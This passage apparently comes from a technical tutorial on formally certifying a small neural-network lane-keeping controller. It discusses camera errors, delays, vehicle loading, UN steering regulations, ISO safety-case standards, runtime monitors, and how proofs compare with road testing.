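The state never leaves the ellipsoid, so these two rows cover the swing on the way back as well as the starting position. They add two small matrices to the LMIs.

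### Lane errors from a camera

The proof assumes that the policy receives the true offset and heading error. A real car estimates them, usually from camera images, and the estimates are inaccurate, late and sometimes missing.

A constant measurement error shifts the line that the car follows. If the camera reads 10 cm too far to one side, the car settles 10 cm off. With the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, which steers by $u=-0.149e-1.11e_\theta$ for small errors, a camera mounted only one degree askew makes the car settle 13 cm from the line.

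An analyst can include measurement errors in the LMIs as an external input bounded at each step, as with road curvature. These errors also take up part of the allowed input range of every first-layer tanh function. Errors of 10 cm and one degree together add at most 0.065 to the first neuron's input, which is 11% of the allowed range when $\delta=0.6$.

In the scalar loop $x^+=1.1x+\operatorname{sat}(-0.5x)$, misreading $x$ by up to 0.2 acts near zero like a push of up to 0.1, so the state settles within 0.25 of zero instead of at zero. The error has no effect at the outer edge because the correction is already at its limit there, so the loop still holds every $|x|$ up to 5.

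Delay is more dangerous because it can destabilise the loop. The steering uncertainty in the proof contains no delay of a whole sample, and a camera and its software can easily take several. For the two-neuron controller without saturation or steering error, the linear model gives these limits on the total delay around the loop:

| Speed | Largest tolerable delay |
|---|---|
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 0.13 s |
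| 28 m/s (101 km/h) | 0.11 s |
| 36 m/s (130 km/h) | 0.09 s |

Holding each command for 0.02 seconds uses about 0.01 seconds of the allowed delay. The rest has to cover camera exposure, image processing and the steering motor.

The car has no feedback during a dropout, when the camera loses the lane. If this happens while the car points one degree off and the wheels stay straight, the car drifts at 0.49 m/s and reaches the line in 1.7 seconds. If the dropout coincides with the start of a bend of 200 m radius, the car reaches the line in 0.66 seconds. A proof that includes dropouts would need a limit on their length and a rule for what the steering does during them.

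### Published proofs that include perception

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes the worst possible estimation error within given bounds at every moment. Its method works backwards from the failure states to find every state from which some permitted sequence of errors leads to failure.

Lin and colleagues' first test resembles lane keeping. An aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, and a neural network estimates its distance from the centreline and its heading from images taken by a camera on the wing. The controller is a simple formula with two gains, one on distance and one on heading. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m from the centreline within 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and set bounds on them that covered a chosen share. The aircraft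 was safe with bounds that covered 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7% the original controller failed, although other choices of the gains still passed. Too much gain on distance made the aircraft overcorrect when the position estimate was wrong, and too much gain on heading let it drift off while the estimates showed it as aligned.

Coverage of 99.68% leaves out one error in 312. At 50 images per second, that means one about every six seconds if the errors are independent, and the proof does not apply at those moments. One bad image is probably harmless, since the method assumes that all the other errors are the worst possible for the aircraft. But bad images tend to come in runs, for example when the sun is low.

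In the second test, a neural controller steers a rover around obstacles in the dark. The rover's position error grows by 0.1 m per second until the rover turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues bounded the network's commands with alpha-beta-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier from the previous section, and then computed the unsafe states on a grid. The two steps took about half an hour in total. Grid methods have a small numerical error. They also simulated the rover's original predictive controller 10,000 times from each grid state with random estimation errors. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states because random errors mostly cancel over time, while the dangerous ones persist in one direction, like the error from a misaligned camera.

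*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability. Conformal prediction sorts the errors from past runs by size and uses one near the largest as the bound. A new run under the same conditions then stays within the bound with the chosen probability. Perception errors are much larger in some places than in others, so Geng and colleagues divide the track into regions with separate bounds.

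They applied this to a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to take a corner. A neural network and a filter estimate the car's position and heading relative to its path, and a simple controller steers fully left or fully right ten times a second. With bounds from 2,000 runs and a target of 95%, the analysis showed that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls for 50 steps. The bounds held in about 97% of another 2,000 runs. Most versions of the analysis took 150 to 230 hours of computing. A coarser version took 74 hours and still guaranteed 20 cm, but the coarsest took 49 hours and guaranteed only 9 cm.

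A 95% guarantee over five seconds is far too weak for a road car. An hour of driving contains 720 five-second stretches, so the bounds could fail in 36 of them. More data would strengthen the guarantee only slowly. With $N$ runs, conformal prediction can guarantee a probability of at most $N/(N+1)$, so a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about a million runs, all collected under the conditions in which the car will later drive.

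Both methods treat the camera and its network as a source of bounded errors. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) bounds the image itself. The method divides a scene into objects, works out how each one shifts or rotates as the state changes, and derives limits on every pixel. A network verifier can then propagate these limits through the controller. The guarantee is deterministic, and the method suits networks that steer directly from images. So far, Estornell, Jung and Everett have applied it to standard simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Lane markings would also move predictably across the image, but the effects of rain, shadows and worn paint would be less predictable.

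### Speed, load, wind and grip

Most coefficients of the lateral error model depend on speed, and the delay limits above show one consequence. A manufacturer would therefore need certificates that cover the whole speed range, including speed changes during a manoeuvre.

Load matters most when it shifts the centre of gravity. A 300 kg load over the rear axle moves the centre of gravity back by 26 cm, and 24 cm is enough to cancel the rear tyres' tendency to swing the nose back towards the direction of travel. The coefficient of −26.3 in the fourth row of the model would then become slightly positive. In practice the rear tyres stiffen under load, which offsets part of the change, but a certificate for the empty car does not cover the loaded one.

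Crosswind acts as an outside push. A steady side force of 1,000 N, applied half a metre ahead of the centre of gravity, moves the two-neuron car about 5 cm off its line. The wheels may also be slightly misaligned. Adding up the steady effects gives a rough budget for the 0.85 m:

| Steady effect at 28 m/s | Room used |
|---|---|
| Bend of 200 m radius | 27 cm |
| Rear corner swinging out in the bend | 4 cm |
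| Heading estimate wrong by 1° | 13 cm |
| Offset estimate wrong by 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Side wind of 1,000 N | 5 cm |
| Wheels misaligned by 0.2° | 2 cm |
| Left over | 24 cm |

The remaining 24 cm has to cover gusts, the swing on entering the bend, and every error that changes with time. Feedforward or an integrator would recover most of the 27 cm.

The linear tyre model fails when grip is low, so any bound on the slip angles in the second LMI has to suit the slipperiest road on which the system may operate.

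### Timing and retrained weights

The proof assumes a new measurement and a new command every 0.02 seconds. A 30 Hz camera supplies an image only every 0.033 seconds, so the policy sometimes acts on the same image twice. If the computer occasionally misses a deadline, the loop switches between two sampled models, and a Lyapunov function that works for one may not work for the other. The usual fix is to require a single $P$ to satisfy the LMIs for every sampling interval that can occur.

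Any change to the weights voids the certificate, including retraining and rounding the weights to fewer digits to suit a cheaper chip. Renewing the certificate takes little effort compared with road testing. For the 64-neuron policy, the search with the off-by-one constraint took about 25 minutes on a laptop. It is sensible to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights with the certificate, so the car can check at start-up that it is running the certified network.

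### Steering limits in the regulations

The 30-degree limit in the example is far beyond what a production lane-keeping system may use at speed. UN Regulation 79 governs steering equipment in many countries. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018) reproduces the version with the 02 series of amendments, which took effect in 2017. For lane-keeping assistance in cars, it sets these requirements:

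- The manufacturer specifies a maximum lateral acceleration, which may not exceed 3 m/s².
- The sideways jerk, averaged over half a second, stays within 5 m/s³.
- The driver can override the system with a force of no more than 50 N.
- After at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel the system shows a warning, and after at most 30 seconds it adds a sound. It switches off no later than 30 seconds after that.

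At 28 m/s, a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² corresponds to a bend of 261 m radius and a steady wheel angle of 1.05 degrees, about one twenty-ninth of the limit in the proof. The tightest bends in the training range need 3.9 m/s² at this speed, so a system within the rule could not follow them. The jerk rule limits the change in lateral acceleration to 2.5 m/s² in any half second, and a sudden steering step of about 0.9 degrees reaches that limit.

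These rules also limit the size of any certified region that respects the lane. With 3 m/s² available, a car at the lane centre can stop a sideways drift of at most $\sqrt{2\times3\times0.85}=2.3$ m/s before it reaches the line. A car heading 4.6 degrees off course drifts at that speed, and the jerk rule lowers the limit further. No policy that follows the rules can exceed this limit, however it is trained. A realistic certificate therefore needs a saturation limit near one degree instead of 30, and a policy trained to issue commands that small.

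The regulation does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. If the system reaches its limits and a front tyre starts to cross the marking, the system has to keep assisting and warn the driver. The general test provisions require a level surface with good grip and a car loaded to its maximum permitted mass. The 2020 certificate therefore applies to a car of a different weight from the one tested, and neither the tests nor the certificate covers a wet road.

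Regulators have argued about the acceleration limit, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020). In 2020, AVERE, a European association for electric transport, proposed allowing up to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 60 km/h, falling to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, without heavy rain and above 4 °C. The United Kingdom suggested letting the system exceed the limit when it could not otherwise hold the lane, such as on a tightening curve. In February 2021, the Netherlands objected that a revised proposal could lead drivers to confuse modes and rely too much on the system. France, the UK and the European Commission supported the proposal, but the working group put it on hold.

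The regulation has changed in other ways since 2017. GlobalAutoRegs' *01 series of amendments* lists a 03 series in 2018, a 04 series in 2022 and a proposed 05 series on emergency lane keeping. The 03 series matters most for a certificate because it requires an audit of the manufacturer's methods for ensuring safety. A designer should check the limits above against the series that applies to the vehicle.

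UN Regulation 171 covers more capable systems, called driver control assistance systems, which can steer and control speed over longer stretches while the driver remains responsible. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group adopted a proposal in June 2025 that ties certain automated steering functions to that regulation.

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the system rather than the driver performs the driving task. An amendment reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive industry portal, calls the regulation the first regulatory step for automated driving. It applies to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and oncoming traffic is physically separated. A later amendment raised the original speed limit of 60 km/h to 130 km/h. Where no more specific rule applies, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according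 to the text on the legal database Lexploria.

That standard is about what the car does in traffic, and a proof of convergence to the lane centre covers only a small part of it. UN work on a global regulation for automated driving systems goes further by centring on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe.

### A certificate in a safety case

Three ISO documents shape such arguments for cars. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor or a software error. It rates each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and requires more rigorous methods for higher ratings. It lists formal verification among the methods for checking software. A certificate could support the claim that the steering algorithm meets its specification, even when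 the steering mechanism over- or understeers by up to 10%, but it would not cover a frozen camera image or a failed motor.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design rather than from a fault, typically a camera mistaking a tar seam for a lane marking. Under the standard, engineers look for the conditions that trigger such hazards. A certificate's assumptions are a good starting list, because each one, such as linear tyres or a steering mechanism at rest, suggests testing a situation where it fails.

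ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts this work to machine learning. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, its training data, and an assurance argument that brings the evidence together. A certificate can serve as evidence for one requirement, that the network returns the car to its line from a stated set of states.

In the safety case, the certificate supports one claim, and every condition of the proof becomes a claim that needs support from elsewhere:

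| Condition | Evidence before release | Check while driving |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate lane errors | Camera errors measured on many roads | Compare camera, map and motion sensors |
| Linear tyres | Track tests on wet and dry surfaces | Compare the rate of turn with the model |
| Known speed and load | Certificates for the full range | Switch off outside the range |
| Steering error gain of at most 0.1 | Bench test at many frequencies | Compare commanded and actual wheel angle |
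| Certified weights | Fingerprint stored with the certificate | Compare fingerprints at start-up |

Updates need the same treatment. Under Regulation 79, the manufacturer must notify the approval authority of every change to the vehicle type, and the authority may accept the change or require a further test report. A renewed certificate would help show that an update has not reduced the car's ability to recover.

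### Monitoring the conditions on the road

No analysis before release can show that the certificate's conditions hold on a particular day. In *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason to run monitors in the vehicle. Their monitor is an interval observer, which computes lower and upper limits for every state from the current measurements. Two auxiliary networks bound the controller's output from below and above. The team tested the method in a simulation of lateral vehicle control.

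The limits remain valid if a certain matrix has no negative entries off its diagonal, because the gap between a limit and the true state then can't change sign. The lateral error model has only one negative off-diagonal entry, the −26.3 that multiplies the heading error, and an observer that measures heading can cancel it. The method still relies on a correct model and exact measurements, but a measurement outside its predicted interval shows that some condition has failed, though not which one.

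The certificate itself provides another monitor, which takes very little computing. On a straight road and with local sectors alone, the first LMI implies that the quantity

$$V(\zeta_{K+1})+\lambda_\Delta\sum_{k=0}^{K}\bigl(0.01\,p_k^2-q_k^2\bigr)$$

falls at every step, where $p$ is the saturated command and $q$ is the difference between the actual wheel angle and that command. A car with a wheel-angle sensor can compute both. If the quantity rises by more than sensor noise can explain, a condition of the proof no longer holds. The sum is also informative on its own, because it can become negative only if the steering mechanism is outside its bound or did not start from rest. Wheels that follow one sample late would make it negative at the first command.

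A monitor is useful only if the car can respond in time. The simplest response is to warn the driver, but the driver may need several seconds to take over, and a car on a bend can leave its lane in less than a second. The system therefore needs a fallback, such as a conventional controller with its own certificate, and the monitor has to raise the alarm while the state is still inside the fallback's certified region.

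### Proofs compared with testing

The best argument for proofs is that testing is slow and can miss failures. If a car drives $n$ kilometres without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about $3/n$ per kilometre. Showing a rate below one failure per million kilometres therefore takes about three million kilometres without a failure, and strictly speaking, retraining the network means repeating the test. Simulation is faster, but in the rover experiment even 10,000 random runs from each state missed some unsafe states. A proof covers all of these states at once, but only for the model it uses.

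The case for putting testing and monitoring first is that the model leaves out most of what goes wrong. Engineers know the network exactly, but they are less certain how the camera, the tyres and the weather will behave, and the certificate rests on assumptions about nearly all of that behaviour. Three million test kilometres include rain, roadworks and faded markings, even if nobody thought to model them.

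For a lane-keeping system with a small network, the second argument seems stronger, and most of the effort should go into perception, road tests and monitors. The proof is still worth having because it takes minutes to renew and covers situations that road tests rarely reach. Test cars spend nearly all their time close to the lane centre, so they provide little evidence about how the car recovers when it is 70 cm off centre and heading further away.
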